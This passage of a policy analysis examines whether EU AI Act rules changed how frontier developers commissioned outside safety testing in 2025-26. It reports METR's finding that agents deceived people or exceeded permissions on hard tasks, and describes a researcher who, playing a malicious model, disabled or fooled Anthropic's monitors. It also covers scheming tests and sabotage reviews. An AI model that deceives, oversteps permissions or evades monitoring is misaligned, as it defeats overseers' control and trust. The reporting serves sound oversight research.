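The odds of a general postponement fell in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk rules. The Trump administration had been pressing Brussels to soften its technology rules and threatening tariffs, The Express Tribune reported. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission had not raised the "outdated" compute threshold for models with systemic risk. A higher threshold would have freed some developers from the evaluation duty.

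Meta was still seeking a delay on 26 March 2026, when it sent the German digital ministry a two-page paper. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity* asks for a pause in the whole framework, expressly including general-purpose models, until at least August 2028, and objects to limiting the delay to the high-risk rules. The paper carries no author's name, but the Lobbyregister entry *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2025) lists it among the submissions of Meta's German subsidiary.

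Lawmakers kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, as Wilson Sonsini noted. The Digital Omnibus moved the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into certain regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Heuking (2026), a German law firm, dates the provisional deal to 7 May 2026, Parliament's approval to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A developer that had waited for the provisional deal before preparing had 87 days left before enforcement began, just over the twelve weeks it would need to find an evaluator and complete a first outside assessment.

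### What the industry gives as its reasons

The Frontier Model Forum published its account of outside assessment on 4 August 2025, two days after the duties began. It describes three uses:

- **Confirmation.** Outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun a test whose result was close to a danger threshold, review whether a test measures what it should, or examine the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision.
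- **Robustness.** Outsiders apply methods of their own. The Forum mentions METR's tests of autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model hides what it is really trying to do. Others attack the safeguards as a criminal might.
- **Supplementation.** Outsiders provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who can recognise a dangerous use that an AI researcher would miss.

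The Forum's report does not list fines among these motives. That is weak evidence that fines didn't matter to developers, because the Forum excluded assessments of regulatory compliance from the report, and an industry association would be unlikely to write that its members hire testers to avoid punishment.

Even so, the stated motives change the comparison. A company that needs a biologist's help to judge a model needs it before release, whether or not regulators can issue fines. If the company would have paid for that help anyway, the EU rules add nothing to its costs, and its k is zero. The formula then applies only to what the company would not otherwise have bought, such as a second evaluator, two more weeks of testing, or an assessment of manipulation as well as biological weapons.

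Brundage and colleagues add commercial motives, arguing that independent assessment helps developers win the trust of business customers and government agencies, and stand out when they compete for contracts. These gains belong in B in the formula. But the paper advocates auditing, and several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so it is better evidence of what developers could gain than of why they acted. Brundage and colleagues also concede that market incentives differ between companies, since some developers sell little to businesses and others may profit in the short term from cutting corners.

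The closest thing to direct evidence of a European motive comes from Campos, who was surprised, in conversations with company representatives, by how much higher they ranked the Code than voluntary promises such as those developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. He attributed this to their concern about regulation and about selling in the EU. This is one observer's account of private conversations, and it concerns the Code as a whole rather than outside testing.

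The reasons to wait are therefore better documented than the European reasons to start early. Companies publicly asked for delay, and their own association described the shortage of assessors, the cost and the security risks. The idea that early testing would reduce fines or win the AI Office's goodwill is still mostly an inference from the law.

Developers' behaviour could help to distinguish between the motives. If the expected fines mattered most, outside testing should have increased as August 2026 approached, particularly for models that would stay on sale, and signatories should have extended it to all four of the Code's specified risks. The Frontier Model Forum instead describes companies using outsiders most for models near a dangerous level of capability and for subjects their own staff do not know well, whatever the date.

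## What developers did about outside assessment during the year

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each named outside organisations that tested its flagship model before release. xAI and Mistral had not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had used outside testers before the duties began, and nothing public shows that they gave testers more time as the year went on. Meta changed the most, although it is the only one of the six that refused to sign the Code.

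Most of the evidence comes from two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which compares AI companies' safety practices. The December 2025 edition covers evidence up to 8 November 2025. The July 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it misses the last two months before enforcement.

### How the index is made

The institute's staff collect what companies publish, including system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), and send each company a survey. A panel of outside experts, eight in 2025 and seven in 2026, then grades the companies from A to F in six areas. Each panellist decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades. Outside testing before release is one of six indicators in the risk assessment area.

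Nearly all information about testing time and access comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify their claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Companies can also skip questions or ignore its survey. In 2026, five of the nine companies replied, and xAI and Mistral were among those that did not. Anthropic replied in both years but did not disclose how much time its testers had.

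The index also examines only one flagship model per company. For Anthropic in 2026 that was Claude Opus 4.7, although the company considered its Mythos Preview model more capable. The institute also has a stake in the subject, since it lobbied for the Code to require third-party testing. Its tables of evidence are more useful here than its grades, which combine outside testing with many other factors.

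### Late 2025

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared companies' practices with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code. The table combines that comparison with the companies' survey answers. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Risks tested | Highest access | Longest continuous access before release | Who controlled publication |
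|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Misalignment, such as scheming | Early version of the model | Not disclosed | Testers could publish after Anthropic's review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, deception, weak safeguards | Helpful-only model | Over two and up to three weeks | OpenAI had to approve findings from before release |
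| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, extremism | Model with safety filters off | Over three and up to five weeks | Google, in its own summary |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | Not disclosed | Helpful-only model | Over five weeks | Testers could publish after xAI's review |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | – | – | – | – |

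The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, not as a minimum. The longest access any tester had was at most 15 business days at OpenAI, between 15 and 25 at Google, and more than 25 at xAI. Other testers may have had much less.

The three periods also provide little evidence about the year after August 2025, because most or all of the testing took place before that year began. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, so a tester with more than two weeks of access must have started in July. Google's testers used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May, and xAI released Grok 4 in July.

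Among the signatories' models in the table, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after the duties began. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 29 September. Unless the institute had access to another version before 22 September, it had five working days to assess the model, while the Code's example is 20.

xAI reported the longest access but provided the least information to support the claim. It did not name its testers or say what they had looked for. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless advised it to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

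The 2025 panel concluded that companies did not meet the Code's standards for independent oversight. The Future of Life Institute cited limits on what testers could publish and Google's payments to testers as examples. Neither clearly breaks the Code, which gives pre-release testers no right to publish and forbids financial dependence but not fees. The short testing periods are better evidence that companies did less than the Code's drafters intended, but they do not prove a breach either.

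### Mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute looked at newer models in its next edition and added Mistral.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Risks tested | Highest access | Longest continuous access before release | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, misalignment | Pre-release versions, with the model's full chain of thought | Not disclosed | Testers could publish after Anthropic's review |
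| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception and sabotage, weak safeguards | Helpful-only model, with chain of thought where needed | Over two and up to three weeks | OpenAI had to approve findings from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Model with safety filters off | Over two and up to three weeks | Google, in its own summary |
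| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, weak safeguards | Helpful-only model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned | – | – | – | – |

**Meta** had gone from not mentioning outside testing to naming eight organisations, though that number somewhat overstates how much independent testing it had. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biological security, but their work included planning experiments and interpreting results, which is closer to consultancy than to independent testing. Scale AI checked whether the model resisted harmful requests, but it could hardly count as independent under the Code, since Meta has owned almost half of it since June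 2025. Apollo Research and the cybersecurity firm Irregular did the work that most resembles what the Code calls for. Even so, Meta named more outside organisations than Anthropic did, although Anthropic had promised to use them and Meta had not.

**Google DeepMind** used the same three named testers as before but gave them less time. The longest access any of them had was between two and three weeks, down from between three and five. The shorter period may reflect a smaller upgrade, since Google did not regard Gemini 3.1 Pro as a "new" flagship under its own safety framework. The last model it had given that status was Gemini 3 Pro. Google also made what it called very minor changes to the model after the final round of safety tests and did not mention them in the model card. The four subjects its testers covered now match the Code's four specified risks, with the labels "loss of control"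 and "harmful manipulation" replacing "autonomy" and "extremism and radicalisation" from 2025.

**OpenAI** changed little about its outside testing. It had the most varied group of testers in both editions, and the longest access it gave them was the same length. The UK AI Security Institute also saw unpublished details of OpenAI's safeguards, such as the design of its misuse monitor and the reasoning of the models that run it. Weaknesses are much easier to find with these details than by testing from the outside.

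METR is missing from the GPT-5.5 row because it chose not to evaluate that model directly. OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and to a longer joint project on the risks of automated AI research and loss of control. METR did evaluate a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

**Anthropic** named fewer outside testers for Claude Opus 4.7 than for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they covered cyberattacks as well as misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute had Opus 4.7 attempt a simulated attack on a company's network, and examined how it behaved with and without its written reasoning. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on its own tests and on eleven expert "red-teamers", who tried to get dangerous help from the model. Some of those experts may well have been outsiders, but the Future of Life Institute does not list them as external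 evaluators.

**xAI** claimed more than five weeks of outside testing for Grok 4, but its model card for Grok 4.1, dated November 2025, specified none. The company had signed the Safety and Security chapter by then. It may have arranged outside testing without disclosing it, or it may have considered Grok 4.1 similar enough to Grok 4 to need no outside evaluator.

**Mistral** signed the whole Code but published no safety framework and mentioned no outside testing of Mistral Large 3. The index does not establish whether that model passed the 10^25 threshold. If it did not, and the Commission had not designated it, the Code's testing clause did not apply to it. Mistral had separately promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, and this promise did not depend on the EU threshold.

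The index does not cover **Microsoft** or **Amazon**, and there is too little evidence to fill a row for either. Microsoft's red team appears in the 2025 table only as a tester of GPT-5, which was developed by OpenAI, a company in which Microsoft is a major investor. METR has piloted risk assessments with Amazon and other companies, but its short description of that work includes no date, model or terms.

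Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for risk assessment both fell from B to C+ between the two editions. This does not show that their outside testing got worse, because the panel's membership had changed, the 2026 survey included new questions about testers' independence, and the grades also cover matters such as controlled trials with human participants.

### How this compares with the Code

Of the four companies that named testers in 2026, only Google reported outside testing for all four risks the Code specifies. OpenAI and Meta reported none for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic reported none for manipulation or for chemical and biological weapons. Since the duty applies to each risk separately, OpenAI and Anthropic would need an exception for the gaps, and they may have had one. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as roughly similar to its predecessor in several respects, which could begin an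 argument that the model is "similarly safe". It would have to make the full argument in a Model Report, which outsiders cannot see.

No company reported letting evaluators retrain a model or examine its internal workings. The survey offered five levels of access, from the ordinary product to direct access to the model's internal activity or weights. The highest any company selected was the third, a helpful-only or base model. Much of this testing would be close to black-box access in the scheme proposed by Charnock and colleagues, who consider such access suitable mainly for minor updates and low-risk models. Chain-of-thought access and the information OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute went somewhat further.

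Google told the institute that it keeps neither the inputs nor the outputs of evaluators' pre-release tests. OpenAI offers the same protection "upon request, if technically feasible", and warned that it isn't always possible for new products. On that description, testers have to ask OpenAI not to keep the data, though under the Code OpenAI should ask them before keeping it.

The testers' independence is harder to judge. In its 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed METR, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency. It did not list Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular in either category, though it said they had no governance ties. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

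Apollo's omission from the list is not an admission that it depends on OpenAI. But if it did depend on OpenAI financially, it would not meet the Code's definition. Apollo was the only organisation that OpenAI named for testing GPT-5.5 for scheming. Google says that it checks its testers' independence, including their commercial dependency, and that payment is not conditional on their conclusions. It did not publish the results of those checks.

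Companies also controlled what the public learned. Testers who examined an OpenAI model before release needed the company's approval to publish details, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system card. But METR published its own account of GPT-5 and found no problem with the changes OpenAI asked for. Google published only its own high-level summaries. According to OpenAI, some of the secrecy came from the testers, because the British and American government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

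Outside testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished after many of the company's staff had begun using the model, while Meta's outside testing finished before that stage. The Code sets the deadline at the model's release on the market, so OpenAI's timing was allowed. But outside testers could not warn of a danger inside the company before staff were exposed to it.

### METR's assessment of four companies

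Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's largest project of the year, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to any product launch.

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought. They also shared non-public information, such as how their staff used AI agents and how they monitored those agents. METR examined whether the agents were able to start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission), whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

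METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's behaviour.

When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

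According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring by playing the part of a malicious model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

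METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The publication terms were better than those for most pre-release tests. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR kept editorial control. METR also stated that, except where noted, it had omitted nothing important to its conclusions.

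The project gave outsiders deeper access than the survey answers describe, but it would not have replaced the tests in Appendix 3.5. It covered only loss of control, not the other three specified risks, and it assessed how companies used models internally, not whether a particular model was safe to release. METR argues that, for this kind of risk, regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of one model at its launch. If METR is right, a company could follow the Code's timetable closely and still have outside assessments done at the wrong time.

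### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also let METR review its written case that its models were safe. In such a review, the reviewer mainly judges whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, rather than testing the model. The final Code does not require such a review, and it would not count as an outside test of the model.

The first review came out on 28 October 2025. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with the reviewers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under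 the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety framework, and did not mention the EU in that explanation.

In early 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in places.

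A separate review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, dealt with the risk that models might automate research and development. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative. The review explains that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion that the risk was very low mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A reader who saw only the conclusion would probably have assumed that the evidence was stronger.

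The 2026 index lists no independent review of any company's safety evaluations, and one panellist criticised Anthropic for having "no independent audit". For Anthropic, the index covered only Opus 4.7, which is probably why that part omits METR's work on the previous model.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It describes the misalignment risk more formally than the other two risks.

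### Updated frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated their general safety frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Anthropic's provides for external reviews of its risk reports and for outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. In February 2026 Anthropic produced a separate compliance framework, which describes how it detects and reports serious incidents under the EU's AI Act and a California law.

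The institute found that the frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. Its panellists complained that OpenAI's leadership could overrule its safety advisers and that Google had no formal audit. Although policies on assessment had become more detailed, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

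Developers could base these documents on a free template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code, and in its summary, independent assessment "may inform decisions" about a model. By November, METR had revised the template to cover the Californian law as well. Under the new summary, outside evaluators would get access to the most capable versions of a model, with minimal safeguards, for each identified systemic risk. METR warned that the template did not represent its recommendations, and its existence does not show that any company used it.

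The companies said little about the Code when they publicly described outside testing. The Future of Life Institute, rather than the companies, compared the Code's requirements with its notes on the 2026 system cards and survey answers. In its entries on outside testing, the institute names evaluators for four companies but records no developer describing a test as a way to meet Appendix 3.5.

### Spending and unpublished reports

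None of these sources includes figures for a developer's spending on outside assessment, the value of a contract, or the number of staff who supported evaluators. The institute did not ask for these figures in its survey. OpenAI disclosed that it offers testers payment and free use of its models, and Google disclosed that it pays for testers' time, but neither gave an amount.

The Frontier Model Forum also helped fund a laboratory trial that tested whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with biological work more than the internet alone does. The index doesn't include a budget for this trial either.

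Investment in outside assessment can therefore be judged only from activity, such as the number of testers, the subjects they covered and the weeks they had. Activity is a poor measure of spending, because eight short contracts may cost less than one long one, and a government institute may test a model for free. The same few organisations also appear repeatedly, so more activity in the tables does not show that the supply of testers has grown. Apollo Research, for example, worked on the 2026 flagships of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 the year before.

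The public record is also incomplete because signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only in some cases. xAI could have given the Office a convincing account of its Grok 4.1 testing while publishing nothing about it. Anthropic could have reported an outside biological test of Opus 4.7 that does not appear in the index.

The unpublished reports could equally show that the public accounts made the outside assessments look better than they were. A system card can name a respected tester without disclosing that the tester had only a few days or asked for access that the company refused. The AI Office can compare those details across companies, but outsiders mostly rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

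## How much of the change can be credited to the EU rules

The EU rules caused a change only if developers would have acted differently without them. Nobody can observe what Anthropic or Meta would have done without the August 2026 deadline, so the question needs indirect tests, such as comparing practice before and after the duties began, comparing signatories with other companies, looking for practices specified only in the Code, and reading developers' own explanations. The results are hard to interpret because other laws, government testing and more dangerous models pushed developers in the same direction during the same months.

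### Practice before the duties began

Outside testing of AI models began before the EU duties did. OpenAI let the group that later became METR test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google had also used outside testers before August 2025. Only a change in such testing, not the fact that it took place in 2026, could therefore be evidence of an EU effect.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful baseline for the Code's safety measures as a whole. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code came out. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they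 found such passages from at least five companies.

Most of what the draft asked for therefore had some precedent in the industry three weeks before the duties began, and a company that did these things in 2026 may have been continuing an earlier practice. But five companies out of more than a dozen is fewer than half, so the Code could still have spread a practice to companies that lacked it.

The mapping has limits as a baseline. Stelling and colleagues did not intend it to indicate legal compliance, and a relevant sentence in a policy document does not show that the company did what it wrote. The five companies may also not be the same for every measure. A second mapping, based on documents from August 2026, would show how far each measure had spread. Ideally, it would separate the measures kept in the final Code from those the drafters dropped. If both groups had spread equally, the Code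 would be an unlikely cause.

Companies also influenced the Code. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "best practice" by what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and companies such as Microsoft commented on the drafts. Where the Code matches a company's practice, the drafters may have copied the company.

It is also unclear what date to use as the baseline. The Decoder reported that the first draft of November 2024 already called for independent testing, so a developer could have started preparing nine months before the duties applied. In that case, practice in mid-2025 already reflects part of the EU rules' effect, and comparing it with 2026 understates that effect.

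Even so, the comparison gives little sign that the duties increased outside testing at the three laboratories that already did it. OpenAI's longest period of access stayed the same and Google's became shorter. Human uplift studies, a demanding kind of test that measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm, became less common. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5, and Anthropic, which ran uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, ran none for Opus 4.7. The Code lists these studies as an example of an evaluation method but does not require them, so neither company broke a promise. Still, one would not expect fewer trials if the deadline had made companies test more.

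### Signatories and other companies

If the Code caused outside testing, signatories should do more of it than companies that refused to sign. The Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, three of them Chinese:

| | Named outside testers for its flagship | Named none |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Safety and Security chapter | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | xAI, Mistral |
| Did not sign | Meta | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

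Three of the five signatories to the Code named testers, as did one of the four other companies. Chance could easily produce this difference even if the Code had no effect. There are 126 ways to pick four companies from the nine, and in 45 of them, or 36%, at least three of the four are signatories. If xAI had named a tester and Meta had not, all four companies naming testers would have been signatories, and the figure would have been 4%. The result depends too heavily on two companies to support a statistical conclusion.

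The companies also chose whether to sign the Code, a problem that including more companies would not solve. A developer that already hired outside testers gave up little by promising to continue, while one that disliked outside testing had a reason to refuse. The table could therefore look the same if testing led companies to sign, rather than the reverse. The effect of signing is also hard to separate from that of nationality, since none of the Chinese companies signed. They work under different laws at home and may differ from the American companies in many ways unrelated to the Code.

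The Future of Life Institute's overall scores have the same weaknesses. On its scale from 0 to 4.3, the five signatories average 1.59 and the other four companies 0.89. But the signatories' scores range from Anthropic's 2.66 to Mistral's 0.33, the lowest of all nine, and that range is more than three times the gap between the two averages. Signing the Code is also one of the index's 37 indicators, which gives signatories a small automatic advantage.

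*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that signatories of the Code averaged 11.2 points more than the five non-signatories in its sample. Most of the gap came from disclosures about how models are used after release. The index nevertheless concluded that the EU policy's impact on corporate transparency had so far been minimal, because the EU could not yet impose penalties and the Code had come out midway through the index's data collection.

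In the German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE*, the non-signatories scored higher than signatories in four categories, including training data (51.2% to 45.1%) and computing and energy (16.7% to 5.6%). A plausible reason is that more of them release their models' weights for anyone to download, which requires them to explain how the models are built and accessed. So whether signatories look more open depends largely on which disclosures one counts.

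Signing the Code is weak evidence that the EU rules changed a developer's behaviour, as Meta's record shows most clearly. Meta refused to sign, yet in early 2026 it gave METR access to its most capable internal models, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did. The Code did not require any developer to take part in that assessment, so signing does not explain why the other three did either. METR's progress report on the project does not mention the EU.

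None of this rules out an effect of the Act itself. Article 55 applies to Meta as much as to Google, so if the Act had led every company to hire testers, signatories and non-signatories would look alike. Comparing the two groups can at best isolate the effect of signing.

### Practices that only the Code asks for

A developer can have many reasons to hire a biosecurity firm before a launch, but it has far fewer to publish criteria for choosing among researchers who apply to examine a model already on sale. If several signatories had begun publishing such criteria after August 2025, the Code would be the obvious explanation.

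Measure 3.5 of the Code calls for those criteria and for free access after release, and Measure 7.4 calls for companies to explain their choice of pre-release evaluator.

It is unclear whether any company published selection criteria or offered free access on the terms of Measure 3.5. The 2026 index records no example of either, but its survey questions on external testing concerned the period before release, so such a programme might not appear in it. Outsiders also cannot see a company's explanation of its choice of evaluator, which goes to the AI Office in the Model Report.

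Some practices that did appear look similar but have other explanations:

- **Bug bounties.** The Code lists these rewards for finding flaws as one way to monitor a model after release. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method that defeated GPT-5.5's biological safeguards on all five of its test questions. Google and Meta, however, had started their programmes in 2023. OpenAI's participants also had to keep their findings confidential, whereas Measure 3.5 protects evaluators who publish.
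- **Testing of released models.** OpenAI gives outside assessors free credits as needed and lets them publish without its approval if they test a model already on the market. This comes fairly close to Measure 3.5, but OpenAI did not present it as a response to the Code, and anyone with an ordinary account can test a released model.
- **Information about independence.** OpenAI's 2026 list of testers without financial ties to it fits the Code's demand for independence, but it answered a new question in the Future of Life Institute's survey. OpenAI may have had the same arrangements a year earlier, when nobody had asked.

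Developers' attention to manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, is the change most likely to be a distinctively European effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* noted that Google's latest safety framework mentions this risk in wording that directly matches the Code's. By 2026 Google's outside testers covered it too. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run campaigns to suppress votes or polarise a country, although its own safety framework did not call for a decision on that risk.

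This suggests the Code had some influence, but researchers had studied manipulation before it. Google's evaluation draws on a classification of manipulative techniques that El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024, months before the Code's first draft. Anthropic did its testing internally. The Future of Life Institute found no manipulation evaluation in OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had signed the same chapter of the Code. If the Code had been the main reason for this work, OpenAI would probably have done it too.

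The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. If developers later adopt definitions from that work, the Office's influence on the terms of testing will be easier to trace.

### What developers say about their reasons

Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. The deadline probably explains why OpenAI published the account that week, but it does not explain the work itself. OpenAI had changed little about its outside testing since GPT-5, and a practice from early 2025 can align with the Code even though the Code dates from July 2025.

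OpenAI also had an interest in the claim, because the Commission supervises signatories mainly against the Code and a signatory gains from presenting its existing practices as compliance. A better statement would link the rule to a decision, such as giving testers another two weeks because of Appendix 3.5. None of the companies' published accounts of their outside tests includes such a statement.

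Anthropic's February 2026 compliance framework came closer to linking a change to the EU AI Act, but it also cites a Californian law and covers incident reports rather than outside testers.

A company that wants lighter regulation also has a reason to understate the rules' effect by claiming that it would have tested its models anyway. Requests that companies made in private, or that hurt their reputation, may therefore be more informative than their announcements. Microsoft lobbied in April 2025 to make outside assessment voluntary, which suggests that it expected the clause to constrain it. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies also defend freedoms they don't plan to use.

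The AI Office is better placed to find out how much of the change the EU rules caused. Under Measure 10.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the Office on request. An internal record from October 2025 of why a company extended a test or hired a second evaluator would be better evidence than any announcement made just before enforcement.

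### Other causes and their dates

Several other pressures could have produced the same changes. Some began well before the EU duties, and others arrived during the year.

| Date | Cause | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Leading developers make safety commitments at the Seoul summit | Safety frameworks and some outside evaluation |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI | US government tests of their models |
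| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Fuller frameworks and more disclosure about outside testers |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown software flaws | More testing for cyberattacks |
| June 2026 | The US Commerce Department orders the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 | Earlier access for the US government |
| Throughout | Business customers want assurance | Outside tests that a company can advertise |

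**The Seoul commitments** explain why so many companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed, but they explain less about which companies used outside testers. Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai had all made the commitments, yet by mid-2026 Meta was the only one of the four that had named any testers for its flagship model.

Government institutes did much of the testing in the public record. The UK AI Security Institute is the only outside organisation that the index lists for Claude Opus 4.7, and both it and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested GPT-5.5. The UK institute was already doing pre-release testing in 2024. These relationships would very probably have continued without an EU deadline, since neither government needed the AI Act to ask for access.

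California's SB 53 is the most serious alternative explanation for what companies disclosed. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the law requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. California could seek civil penalties from January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could impose fines. A company that has to describe its outside testing publicly may not want to report that it had none, even though the law does not require it to hire a tester.

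The law's timing fits Meta's apparent change particularly well, since Llama 4 came out before the law and Muse Spark came out after it. If Meta had already used outside testers for earlier models without naming them, part of that change could be in what it disclosed. The law explains much less about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had named testers before it existed.

The US government's intervention in June 2026 came too late to explain the tests in the index. The Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Fable 5, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Also in June, METR evaluated Sol before its release. If outside testing rose between June and August 2026, the cause could be the approach of EU fines, the fact that the US government had just shown it could take a model off the market, or both.

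**Customer demand** is the hardest cause to date or measure. Brundage and colleagues expect independent assessment to win customers' trust, but they also observe that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Customers can reward a company for naming a respected tester, but they can hardly reward it for giving that tester four weeks instead of two if they never learn how long the tester had.

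The growing capability of AI models probably explains more of the testing itself than any of the legal causes. Meta concluded that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. A result like that gives a company an immediate reason to consult biosecurity specialists. Anthropic found that its latest models had reached the top score on nearly all of its older hacking tests, which made a harder test by the UK institute more valuable.

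The risks that outsiders tested for also offer evidence of why developers hired them. If developers were responding to increasingly dangerous models, testing should concentrate on cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, but if they mainly wanted to satisfy the Code, signatories should have covered manipulation just as thoroughly. Of the companies that named testers, only Google reported outside testing for manipulation. This fits the first explanation better, although a signatory could also have omitted such testing under one of the Code's exceptions.

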